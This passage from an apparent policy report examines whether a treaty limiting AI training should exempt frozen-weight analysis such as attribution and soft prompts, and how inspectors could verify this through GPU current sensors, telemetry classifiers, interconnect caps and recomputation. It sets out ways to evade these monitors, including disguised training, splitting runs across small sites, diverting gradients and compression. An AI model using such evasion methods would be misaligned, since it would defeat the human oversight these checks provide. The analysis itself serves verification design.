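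The technical literature mostly describes optimized inputs in the terms used for training. Lester and colleagues call the numbers in a soft prompt parameters and train them with an optimizer. *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (2025), a survey, classifies soft prompts and prefixes as forms of fine-tuning, even though the original weights don't change. Elsayed and colleagues note that their frame is equivalent to a bias in the first layer, and the treaty lists biases as an example of parameters.

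The algebra behind this is short. If a linear layer computes Wx + b and someone adds a fixed vector p to every input, the result is:

W(x + p) + b = Wx + (Wp + b)

A lab could get the same outputs by adding a stored p to each input or by replacing the bias b with Wp + b. On a literal reading of the treaty, the new bias would count as a changed parameter, while the stored p would count as an input. The same is true of a steering vector, which is a constant added after a layer instead of before it.

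The method in *Skill Neologisms* (Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2026) is even harder to classify as either input optimization or training. The researchers train vectors known as soft tokens for individual skills and add them to the model's vocabulary, so that a user can include the token for a skill in a written instruction. Every training example requires the target skill along with others the model already has. Tokens trained separately worked together in artificial tasks with digits and on a benchmark that requires text combining several skills. Berthon and colleagues describe this as learning without weight updates, but they store the vectors in the embedding matrix, the table that converts tokens into vectors, which is part of the model's parameters. Their method adds entries to this table without changing the existing ones.

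What happens to the numbers after they are computed is therefore a better basis for a legal distinction than where a lab stores them. Deleting a saliency map does not change the model's answers, because the map was only meant for a person to read, whereas deleting a soft prompt or a Cartridge removes an ability from a company's product. Like trained weights, a soft prompt persists between requests and changes the answers to inputs that nobody had seen when it was made.

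Persistence and reuse aren't sufficient on their own, because the written instructions that companies attach to every chatbot conversation also persist and are reused. A drafter could also require that an optimizer fitted the stored result to data or a score. The original weights stay the same in every row of the table.

| Result of the work | Stored and used on new inputs | Fitted by an optimizer |
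|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | No | No |
| Written instructions | Yes | No |
| Hidden states optimized by LatentSeek | No | Yes |
| Text prompt found by gradient search | Only if someone reuses it | Yes |
| Soft prompt, prefix or Cartridge | Yes | Yes |
| Steering vector found by gradient descent | Yes | Yes |
| Unmerged LoRA adapter | Yes | Yes |

A rule that required both conditions would treat the last three rows as training. It would exclude saliency maps and LatentSeek, whose benefit ends with each answer and whose computation must be repeated for the next question. It might also cover text prompts that a red team uses to defeat a model's safeguards, because the team may keep a list of them to try on later versions. The drafter could exclude such a list by limiting the rule to results that a developer deploys with a model to improve its performance.

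The condition also shouldn't depend on gradients. Hsu and Lai construct their soft prompts by solving systems of linear equations, without a backward pass. The treaty's definition isn't limited to gradients, so it would cover their method if the drafters stated that stored, optimized inputs count as parameters.

The EU guidelines depend less on that choice, since the compute they count for the largest models isn't limited to parameter updates. The compute used to train a soft prompt could count if the developer trained the prompt before release and supplied it with the model, but it is less clear whether it would count if a customer trained the prompt afterwards for a single task.

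### How much training an input could replace

For training a frontier model from the beginning, the gap is small. Cartridges offer a rough way to measure it. On a 70-billion-parameter model, an ordinary KV cache takes 84 gigabytes per 128,000 tokens, so the cache for 15 trillion tokens of training text would take about 10 million terabytes. Compressing it 38.6 times, the average Eyuboglu and colleagues achieved, leaves about 255,000 terabytes. The model's weights take 0.14 terabytes at 16 bits each. Storing what a model learns in pre-training as an input would therefore take nearly two million times as much space as the weights, and the model would have to access that input for every token. The model would also need to be able to process language before it could use the input.

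A company that wanted to adapt an existing model to work with its own documents, or to perform a narrow task the model could almost do already, could often use a soft prompt or a Cartridge instead of fine-tuning. Soft prompts matched fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks at 11 billion parameters, a size that frontier models passed years ago, and larger models tended to need less help. A law that restricted fine-tuning for such purposes but ignored optimized inputs would therefore have little effect.

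The uncertain case is large-scale post-training, where developers use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at long, difficult tasks. A developer could spend more than the MIRI drafts' post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP on optimizing a large prefix for a frozen model and argue that no training took place. Berthon and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can train soft tokens too. But the experiments with soft prompts, Cartridges and LatentSeek used models with at most 14 billion parameters and far less compute than 10²³ FLOP. They don't show whether a prefix could produce the same gains as a long reinforcement-learning run, and the coin-flip results suggest that some of those gains would require changes to the weights.

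A treaty could deal with this uncertainty without burdening researchers much by applying its existing compute thresholds to stored, optimized inputs. The soft prompts and Cartridges described above would remain far below the reporting threshold, but a developer who optimized a prefix with as much compute as frontier-scale post-training uses would have to report it. Attribution would be exempt at any scale because it produces nothing for the model to use.

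## Whether a monitor can tell analysis from training

To apply a parameter-update test, inspectors need to know whether a chip is changing a model's weights or only analysing the model. They can monitor signals such as electric current and network traffic, or have the operator declare each job and then repeat part of it. Three experiments in 2026 showed that monitors can recognize ordinary training very reliably. None tested gradient-based attribution or input optimization, so it is unknown how often such work would trigger a false alarm.

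### Classifiers that look for training

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. They collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, and the researchers disguised about half of those as something else. Another 352 were ordinary inference, and the remaining 185 were work such as scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering.

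The researchers then fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to 30-second stretches of the readings. It correctly classified 98.2% of the stretches from runs that were not used to fit it. It missed about 1% of the training stretches and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

If the false-alarm rate were the same in a data centre where 10,000 chips were all being used to answer customers' questions, the classifier would wrongly flag about 300 of them in any half-minute. Inspectors could wait for repeated alarms, but this wouldn't help if the classifier kept misclassifying the same kind of work.

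The result also depends on readings that have not been tampered with. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress a chip's own counters.

An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and sampled the current about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. For each model they recorded inference, full fine-tuning, LoRA, and training that adds up several gradients before each update. Their random forest classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained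 on.

### Why the optimizer update stands out

Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update was the most recognizable sign of training. Forward and backward passes consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. The update does very little arithmetic on each number it fetches from memory, so those units are idle much of the time and the chip draws less current.

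The researchers built an extra rule around this dip, to catch training that the classifier had labelled as inference:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median current)

If the current is usually 10 units and falls to 3.2, the depth is 0.68, which was typical of the disguise that was hardest for the classifier to detect. The current is fairly steady during forward and backward passes, so their depth is close to zero. The rule also checks the frequencies in the dip so that an idle chip doesn't trigger it.

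Judging from how the rule works, it would probably not flag attribution on a frozen model, which involves no optimizer update. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded no job that ran backward passes without an update, and each of their training recordings contains at least one complete update.

Input optimization is harder to predict because the software changes the image or soft prompt after each backward pass, and that step might cause its own small dip. LoRA updates also change relatively few numbers, yet the rule helped catch at least 98% of disguised LoRA training. Greedy coordinate gradient search might be easier to mistake for inference, because almost all of its computation is forward passes.

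The main classifier might flag attribution even if the extra rule did not. It uses 30 features of the current, including how regularly its pattern repeats, and a program that alternates between forward and backward passes could resemble training by those measures.

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could also mistake analysis for training. They argue that the backward pass's energy use makes training hard to hide, but attribution also needs a backward pass. The classifier can't measure energy per token anyway, because the chip's counters don't record how much text the chip has processed. It separates training from inference by how the readings change over time and ignores absolute levels of power and memory use. Analysis that runs in regular cycles could therefore look like training, but their results can't confirm this because their workload categories include neither attribution nor input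 optimization.

### Comparing a chip's current with its declared work

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a determined operator could probably fool many classifiers, for example by accepting a 20% slowdown to make training look like inference. It suggests an inspector could record the power draw of approved work while reviewing the code, then check that later readings stay close to that baseline. The operator would then have to imitate one particular workload, which is harder than avoiding the usual signs of training.

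In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this idea on one H200 chip and a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and idling. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current over 62 runs, then fitted a detector to recordings of the declared work alone, so it doesn't need examples of training. The detector measures how easily it can separate a five-second stretch from those recordings and flags any that stands out too much.

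The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained disguised training. In a continuous test it found all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The table compares the three monitors on disguises they had not learned from.

| Monitor | Disguised training | Share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 14 single-chip disguises | 94% on average |
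| Rahman and Tajdari | Four disguises spread over several chips | At least 99.6% |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Two disguises designed with inside knowledge of the classifier | 43% and 87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Three of their four disguises | At least 99% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | The fourth disguise | 48% to 88%, or at least 98% with the extra rule |
| Kimpson | Five groups of disguises | At least 99.9% |

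The comparison makes Kimpson's method look somewhat better than it is, because Kimpson didn't test it against the type of disguise that worked best in the other two studies, or against an operator who adapts to the detector. Disguises can also slow training, by 28% to 69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's study.

An alarm from Kimpson's detector shows that the chip did something undeclared, but not that anyone trained a model. The detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged every stretch of a run that discarded all its updates and so left the model unchanged. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but doesn't prove a violation.

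The discarded-update run is the closest any of the three experiments came to frozen-weight analysis, but it may not be very close. Neither the main text nor the appendix specifies whether the software ran the optimizer step before discarding the result. It probably did, because Kimpson groups the run with ordinary training and counts a stretch as training only if it contains a complete optimizer step. If so, the chip's current would still have dipped, which does not happen during attribution.

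Another of Kimpson's results gives some reason to expect false alarms on attribution. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers and applied them to the new recordings. The version that had learned from disguised training labelled every stretch of prompt reading as training, while the version that had learned only from ordinary work did so for 2.4% of them. Kimpson's equipment didn't quite reproduce the original accuracy, which may have contributed to these errors. But reading prompts requires only forward passes, and a classifier that mistakes it for training could easily mistake attribution for training too.

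A lab could declare attribution in advance and let the inspector record it, but this might weaken the monitor. When Kimpson mixed training into the reference recordings, making up 7% of the data used to fit the detector, the detector no longer flagged any full fine-tuning. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so an inspector would have had no warning of the failure. Recordings of attribution might have a similar effect if its current is close enough to that of training, but nobody has measured how similar the two are.

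Kimpson recommends testing a monitor with known training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible. For a lab that declares attribution, a good test would run the same backward passes and then make a real weight update. If the monitor flagged the test but not the attribution, the inspector would have direct evidence that the monitor could distinguish the two.

Research workloads also vary more than those of a chatbot service. Even for text generation, a reference from a single session flagged 29% of the stretches recorded on other days. A change of model, prompt length or attribution method could alter the current much more, so inspectors might have to record a new reference whenever researchers changed their methods.

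### Traffic between machines

Large training runs differ most clearly from attribution in how the chips communicate. In a large run, many copies of the model process different data, and the developer has to combine their gradients so that all the copies receive the same update. For attribution on separate prompts, each group of chips can load its own copy of the frozen model, analyse its own prompts and save the scores without contacting the other groups.

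This difference could be visible in a building's electricity use. During a large run, the chips compute together and then draw less power while they exchange gradients, in a cycle of about a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this signal in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

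Groups of chips that analyse prompts independently don't need to pause at the same moment, so they probably wouldn't produce this signal. But the method detects a regular cycle whatever its cause, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of offline inference might trigger it. Attribution software that processes prompts in synchronized batches might too.

An interconnect limit uses the same difference to prevent large training runs. It caps how fast data can move between small groups of chips, called pods, but leaves the connections inside each pod at full speed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a pod of 128 chips as an example.

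Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea in a project supervised by a MIRI researcher. They used two connected servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training moved between 1 and 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes a second and image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. They propose a limit of 1 megabyte a second, which would permit all the inference they tested once the model was loaded. A real system would need an exception for loading, which briefly exceeds the limit.

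Another test used a training method designed to reduce communication, in which the two servers train separately and combine their results only once every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the run, because the exchanges reached 150 to 200 megabytes a second. Under the proposed limit, sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours.

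Delays would be longer for larger models. The gradients of DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters, take up about 1.3 terabytes. Sending them once at 1 megabyte a second would take more than 15 days, and an ordinary training run has to exchange gradients for every update.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test attribution, but its traffic is easy to estimate. A prompt of 1,000 tokens gives 1,000 scores, which take about 2 kilobytes at 16 bits each. A pod could therefore send the results for 500 prompts every second and stay within the limit.

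Training-data attribution could need much more bandwidth. TrackStar's compressed gradients are about 240 kilobytes per passage of training text, so a pod could send out gradients for only about four passages a second. Moving all 87 terabytes of gradients would take 100 pods about ten days. Researchers could avoid most of this traffic by leaving the gradients in the pod that computed them and sending out only the comparison results.

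An interconnect limit would therefore allow most attribution without requiring inspectors to identify it, but it would also allow training inside a pod. At half their rated speed, 128 H100 chips would reach the MIRI drafts' post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about 18 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that LoRA and reinforcement learning may need too little communication for the limit to stop them. Their prototype also relies on software that the operator runs on its own machines and could easily falsify, so a treaty would need network equipment that the inspectors could trust.

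### Recomputing a declared job

An operator who declares a frozen-weight job can give inspectors much stronger evidence than a sensor provides, because they can repeat part of the work. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed an early version of this approach for training:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the weights in its memory and stores a hash of them.
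2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips and ask for the record that matches each stored hash.
4. Trusted computers repeat short parts of the run, from one checkpoint to the next, and compare the results with the saved weights.

Inspectors would need to check relatively few chips to catch the largest runs. Shavit estimates that for an operator with 100,000 H100 chips, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, which used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, would take about 24,000.

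Rounding differences build up from one update to the next, so repeating the training won't produce exactly the same weights, and inspectors have to accept a close match. Researchers have also found ways to forge records that pass some of these checks, and Shavit treats a reliable check as an unsolved problem.

A frozen-weight job should be easier to verify because the weights are supposed to stay exactly the same. Shavit mentions that inspectors could check inference with the same kind of hashes. The approach could extend to attribution as follows:

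1. Before the job, the lab gives the verifier hashes of the model's weights, the prompts and the code.
2. During the job, the lab saves the gradients or scores for each prompt and gives the verifier a hash of each result.
3. After the job, the verifier chooses a random sample of prompts.
4. Trusted computers confirm that the lab has supplied the original weights and prompts, then recompute the sampled results.
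5. The verifier checks that the weights on the lab's chips still match the first hash.

The lab has to hand over the hashes before it knows which prompts the verifier will choose, so it can't repair only the results that will be checked. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar procedure for fine-tuning and inference. A client repeats sampled blocks of the provider's computation inside protected hardware, uses hashes to detect altered records and allows for small rounding differences.

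The two-weight network shows that recomputation can expose an update. With the declared weights of 3 and 0.5, an input of 2 and a correct output of 5, the gradient for the input is −6. If the lab had already updated the weights to 3.04 and 0.74, it would have recorded a gradient of about −2.25. A single update to a large model usually has a much smaller effect, so rounding differences could hide it, but repeated updates would be easier to detect.

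The hash of the weights is more sensitive, because a change to a single parameter alters it. A lab could still change the weights during the job and restore the originals before the final check. Shavit's random snapshots would help detect this, because every snapshot from a frozen-weight job should match the original weights.

This check would take little computation. Recomputing gradients for 300 prompts of 1,000 tokens on a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 8.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or less than three minutes on the equivalent of one H100 running at half its rated speed. The verifier can check each prompt separately, as with forward passes, because every calculation starts from the same weights.

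Baker and colleagues set two conditions for verifying that an operator ran a declared job. Repeating the job must give the claimed results, and producing those results without running the job must be impractical. Attribution could plausibly meet both, since there is no obvious way to produce the right gradients for thousands of prompts without computing them.

But proving that a lab ran one job doesn't prove that it ran nothing else. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes addressing this with compute accounting. The operator's verified workloads would have to account for the capacity of its data centres, as in Clymer's suggestion for inference.

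Accounting could also reveal unnecessary weight gradients, because the job would take about 50% more computation than the verifier's own run. The verifier would then have reason to ask about the extra computation, but the cause might only be untidy code.

Power readings could provide a rough check on the accounts. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examines how much hidden computation is compatible with a given power reading. It does not try to identify the type of work. According to Kimpson, the estimate is much tighter when the verifier can rerun the declared jobs.

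### Copies of the model held elsewhere

The final hash comparison covers only the weights the verifier can inspect. Shavit acknowledges that people can copy a model's weights without leaving a trace. A lab could therefore use weight gradients from a genuine attribution job to update a copy at another site. The recomputed results and the final hash would still match, because the lab ran the job it declared and left the inspected copy unchanged.

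Monitoring the data that leaves the site would make this harder. The weight gradients for a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so sending one set at 1 megabyte a second would take about 39 hours. If the site had the traffic-hashing device proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, an auditor who sampled the right stretch of traffic would find the gradients, unless the lab had carried them out on a storage device.

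Even then, the auditor might not know what the gradients were for. Training-data attribution legitimately produces weight gradients, and a lab could have good reasons to analyse them at another site. The auditor would have to inspect that site to find out whether anyone had used them to update a model.

Shavit recognizes a similar limit for published training records, which can't prove that a company trained no models beyond the ones it declared. Shavit proposes tracking specialized AI chips from the factory to their owners, so that an operator can't build up a large secret stock. This would make a full training run hard to hide, but a site that received finished gradients from elsewhere would need far fewer chips to apply them.

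## How exemptions could be abused and what would limit the abuse

An exemption for frozen-weight work would permit backward passes that a treaty otherwise restricts, provided the model's parameters stay the same. A developer could misuse it in three ways:

- Mislabelling: the developer trains a model and declares the job as analysis.
- Diversion: the developer runs a genuine analysis, then uses its weight gradients to update a copy of the model at another site.
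- Feedback: the developer runs a genuine analysis and later trains on the results. For example, a red team's prompts become training data, or influence scores decide which training examples to keep.

Mislabelling requires lying about the job, but diversion and feedback can happen even when the declaration is accurate, so inspectors would also have to find out what happened to the results.

### What developers have already done

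No country appears to ban backward passes, so no developer has had the chance to abuse an exemption from such a ban. The available evidence comes from related behaviour.

The evidence on mislabelling consists mostly of arguments about incentives. Casper and colleagues expect loose accounting rules to encourage "creative compliance", in which companies obey the wording of a rule while defeating its purpose. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding safety-oriented training from the EU total, because safety techniques can also make a model more capable and the two effects are hard to separate. Neither group describes a developer who passed off training as gradient analysis.

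Diversion is more plausible technically, because developers have already trained models over ordinary internet connections. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examines a family of methods called DiLoCo, which works as follows:

1. Several sites start with the same model, and each trains its own copy on different data for a number of steps.
2. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved, compresses the result and sends it to the others.
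3. The sites average these changes and start the next round from the new weights.

The developers of Covenant-72B, a language model trained with a similar method, compressed the data they sent by a factor of 146 with almost no loss of quality. Rahman simulated a developer who splits a training run among sites too small to need registration. Rahman estimated from the simulation that hardware costing $1.6 million could exceed the MIRI drafts' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and that hardware costing about $31 million could reach 10²⁵.

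DiLoCo also differs from diversion because every site updates its own copy of the weights. A site with frozen weights can supply gradients for only one update before it needs new weights. A run of 10²³ FLOP on a model with 70 billion parameters processes about 240 billion tokens. Even with very large batches of 60 million tokens, that takes about 4,000 updates. The developer would have to load about 4,000 slightly different versions of the model into the exempt site, and inspectors who collected a hash of the weights before each job would notice the changes.

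Feedback is already normal practice. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and Goodfire used Ai2's training data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual examples and test fixes. Neither use broke a rule, and both were meant to improve the models' behaviour. A ban on feedback would stop useful safety work along with any abuse.

### How large a gradient is

At 16 bits per number, an attribution map for a prompt of 1,000 tokens takes up about 2 kilobytes. One weight gradient for a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, or 70 million times as much. A cap on the data that leaves a site could therefore allow attribution maps through while blocking weight gradients. Under a cap of 1 megabyte per second, sending out the gradients for 4,000 updates would take almost 18 years.

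Compression weakens this distinction. A gradient compressed as much as Covenant-72B's would be about 1 gigabyte and take 16 minutes to leave the site. Sending all 4,000 would take about 44 days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites similar research as a reason to doubt that network limits will keep working. In that research, large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth.

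A regulator could lower the cap, but legitimate results can also be large. Scores for each of a model's 5,120 attention heads at each of 1,000 tokens take up about 10 megabytes per prompt, so the results for fewer than 100 prompts would take up as much space as one compressed gradient. Some trained additions are also smaller than many explanations. The default soft prompt for the largest T5 model takes up only 0.8 megabytes at 16 bits per number, and a gradient for it is the same size.

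Inspectors could check a file's contents as well as its size. If a lab declares that it will send out one score per token, trusted computers can recompute a sample of the scores and hold back any file that doesn't match. A gradient disguised as scores would fail this comparison. Inspectors could also round the scores before releasing them, which would leave less room for hidden data.

A cap on incoming data would help too. After each update elsewhere, the frozen-weight site has to load 140 gigabytes of new weights, and loading 4,000 versions at 1 megabyte a second would again take almost 18 years. The developer could send a compressed update instead, but software at the site would have to apply it, which would change the parameters and violate the main condition of the exemption. A cap in both directions, with an exception for loading the declared model once, is therefore much stronger than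 a cap on outgoing data alone.

### Which limits work against which abuse

The table compares five possible limits.

| Limit | Mislabelling | Diversion | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ceiling | Limits the size of a disguised run | Limits how many gradients a developer can compute | Little effect, because useful results can take little compute |
| Declaration in advance | Strong if inspectors rerun a sample | Weak, unless the weights keep changing between jobs | Weak, because the lab may not know its later plans |
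| Ban on training with the results | No effect | Makes diversion illegal but hard to detect | Covers it directly, but also stops safety training |
| Separate supervised machines | Strong | Strong if supervisors also control the output | Little effect once results leave |
| Cap on data entering and leaving | No effect on training inside the site | Strong against full gradients, weaker against small ones | Little effect, because prompts and scores are small |

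A compute ceiling has to apply to a developer's total compute across all jobs and sites. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn of "compute structuring", where a developer splits a training run so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. The term comes from money laundering, where criminals split large deposits to avoid bank reports.

The ceiling must also be far lower than one that would suit an accounting rule. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of a model's training compute. For a model at the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, that is up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 20 times the MIRI drafts' limit on post-training. Omitting that much compute makes little difference to a reported total, but exempting it from a ban would create an enormous loophole.

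Even a low ceiling wouldn't prevent useful feedback. The preference training for Tülu 405B took only about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. Erben and colleagues consider the overall gain marginal but warn that such techniques can greatly improve particular abilities.

Declaring a job in advance works best when someone can settle doubtful cases before the job starts. *Article VIII* of the MIRI draft treaty, from If Anyone Builds It, would create a Research Controls division that would answer researchers' questions about which work the treaty restricts and could change the categories as technology developed. The division would oversee restricted research, including distributed training methods, but drafters could give a similar body the power to decide whether a planned analysis qualified for an exemption.

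A ban on training with the results would be hard to enforce. Inspectors could search a training dataset for prompts that a red team had found, but a developer could rewrite the prompts to avoid a match. If a developer used influence scores to remove bad examples, the remaining dataset would contain no trace of the scores.

A lab could be allowed to train on the results of its analysis if it obtained approval for the training and added the compute used for the analysis to the total. This would do less harm than banning such training. Erben and colleagues already treat active learning, in which a developer selects data based on the model's current performance, as part of training. Selecting data by influence scores would fit that category if the scores came from the model being trained.

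Casper and colleagues also suggest counting resources that a model's developer recently released, for example within the six months before the model's development began. This is meant to stop developers from avoiding the count by publishing their results and then using them as free public data. It would also weaken the incentive to publish prompts that defeat a model's safeguards.

Supervised machines offer the best protection against mislabelling, because the supervisor controls the software and can check that the weights don't change. They can't prevent an undeclared site from using gradients that have already left. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists several responses to distributed training that could also apply to such sites:

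- Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters.
- They could reduce the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, although this would make monitoring more intrusive.
- Internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, although a skilled operator might disguise them.
- Intelligence agencies could search for hidden operations.

A memory limit could catch sites that a limit on the number of chips would miss. The weights and optimizer values for a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 700 gigabytes, assuming the usual 10 terabytes per trillion parameters. Nine chips with 80 gigabytes each could hold them, well below the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' agreement. Rahman therefore recommends registration thresholds for memory as well as computing speed. But a site that only applies updates does so little arithmetic that it could use slower, ordinary memory, so the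 limit would work better against sites that also compute gradients.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Other treaties have had to distinguish forbidden work from permitted research that uses the same materials. Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, in the text published by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, bans biological agents unless a peaceful use, such as preventing disease or protecting against attack, justifies both the kind of agent and the amount. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and the article sets no numerical limit on how much. A country that suspects a violation can ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The Soviet Union could veto the Council's decisions.

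The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 while it was expanding a secret weapons programme. An apparently civilian organization called Biopreparat ran much of the programme, according to Raymond Zilinskas's 2016 paper for CSWMD, a research centre at the US National Defense University. The country's pharmaceutical industry gave Biopreparat a believable cover, and scientists often did offensive and defensive work in the same institutes. In 1992, a deputy foreign minister admitted that banned activities had continued until that March, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*.

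The Soviet Union hid the programme instead of declaring it as protective research, so the case is only partly an example of an abused exemption. The exemption became more important later. According to the CSWMD paper, Russia's official position since Vladimir Putin came to power has been that the Soviet Union did only the defensive research the convention allows.

In September 1992, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to look for physical evidence. Their joint statement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, proposed examining laboratories for equipment or excess capacity "inconsistent with their stated purpose". Russia never provided the promised access to its military institutes. In a comparable check on computation, inspectors would determine whether a lab had far more chips than its declared analysis needed.

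Inspectors can check a frozen-weight job more easily than biological research, because they can rerun the job and confirm that the weights stayed the same. A vaccine researcher and a weapons developer may both need to grow the same dangerous bacteria, and rerunning an old experiment wouldn't show why somebody did it. But misuse of gradients is harder to detect than a biological weapons programme, which needs production plants and test sites, because a developer can copy a file of gradients without leaving any physical evidence.

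### The whaling convention

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling has a broader exemption. Article VIII lets each government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and exempts this whaling from the rest of the convention. The government chooses how many whales the permit covers, and the permit holder may sell the meat.

Japan withdrew its objection to a ban on commercial whaling in 1986 and started a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. The programme's successor, JARPA II, began in 2005 with an annual target of 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia challenged JARPA II before the International Court of Justice.

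In the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges did not try to establish what Japanese officials privately intended. They asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific aims. By 12 votes to 4, they decided that JARPA II did not qualify for the exemption. They accepted that it involved scientific research in a broad sense, but found several problems:

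- The target for minke whales was about twice that of the earlier programme, although the two had similar aims.
- Japan had apparently never studied whether methods that don't kill whales could replace some of the killing.
- The whalers caught only 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks, yet Japan left its targets and research aims unchanged.
- After the killing of about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, and neither addressed the programme's aims.

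The judges also found, by 13 votes to 3, that Japan had met its duty to submit the research plan for review in advance. A developer could likewise file every required declaration and still run a job much larger than its research needed.

Inspectors could apply the Court's test to gradient analysis. Suppose a lab says it wants to learn why a 70-billion-parameter model gives bad medical advice, and requests 10²³ FLOP. Analysing 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Without judging the lab's motives, the inspectors could ask why it needed roughly 36,000 times as much. They could also ask whether forward passes would answer the question, much as the judges asked about methods that don't kill whales.

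The ruling on whale meat allowed a country to sell meat from whales killed for research, but not to raise money by killing more whales than its research needs. A treaty could similarly let a lab train on the results of an analysis, as long as the analysis was no larger than the research required.

However, a court would probably act too slowly for AI. JARPA II had been running for more than eight years when the judges ordered Japan to revoke its permits, whereas a developer can train a large model in months. The order also left Japan's whaling in the North Pacific untouched and did not rule out future research whaling (Payne, 2014, *Australia v. Japan*). Whaling is also easier to measure than gradient use, because each dead whale counts once against a permit, while a developer can reuse one set of gradients at any number of sites.

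### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a list of acceptable purposes with limits on quantity. For the most dangerous chemicals, known as Schedule 1, it permits only research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective uses. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets stricter conditions for larger amounts:

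| Place of production | Permitted amount | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | Within the country's one-tonne limit | Declarations and inspections |
| One other facility for protective work | Up to 10 kg a year | Declarations and inspections |
| Other approved facilities for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Up to 10 kg a year each | Declarations and inspections |
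| Laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g a year each | No international declaration or inspection |

The annex also limits each reaction vessel at the small-scale facility to 100 litres and bars its production lines from running continuously. A new declared facility must give 180 days' notice before it starts work. Inspectors at the 10-kilogram sites check that the amounts fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemicals.

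These rules avoid several weaknesses of the other two treaties. Inspectors can measure a quantity without deciding what a scientist intended, and small laboratories don't have to do the paperwork. The 100-gram exemption doesn't cover protective work, which is the closest to weapons development. A similar rule for AI might require declarations even for small jobs if a lab planned to train on the results.

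Less is publicly known about how well the quantity limits have prevented cheating, but the list of chemicals did change slowly. Governments first added to Schedule 1 in 2019, 22 years after the convention took effect, according to the *Declarations Handbook* (2022) from the OPCW, which carries out the inspections. AI rules would need much faster updates because the compute needed for a given AI capability falls every year, whereas a lethal dose of a nerve agent stays the same.

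Gradients are also harder to track than chemicals because they can be copied. When a laboratory sends 50 grams of a chemical to another site, its own stock falls by 50 grams, so inspectors can compare production, use and stocks. A lab that sends out a gradient still has the original, and its compute records don't show how many copies exist. A limit on compute can restrict how many gradients a lab produces, but controlling where they go requires separate checks on the lab's output.

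### A university group and a large laboratory

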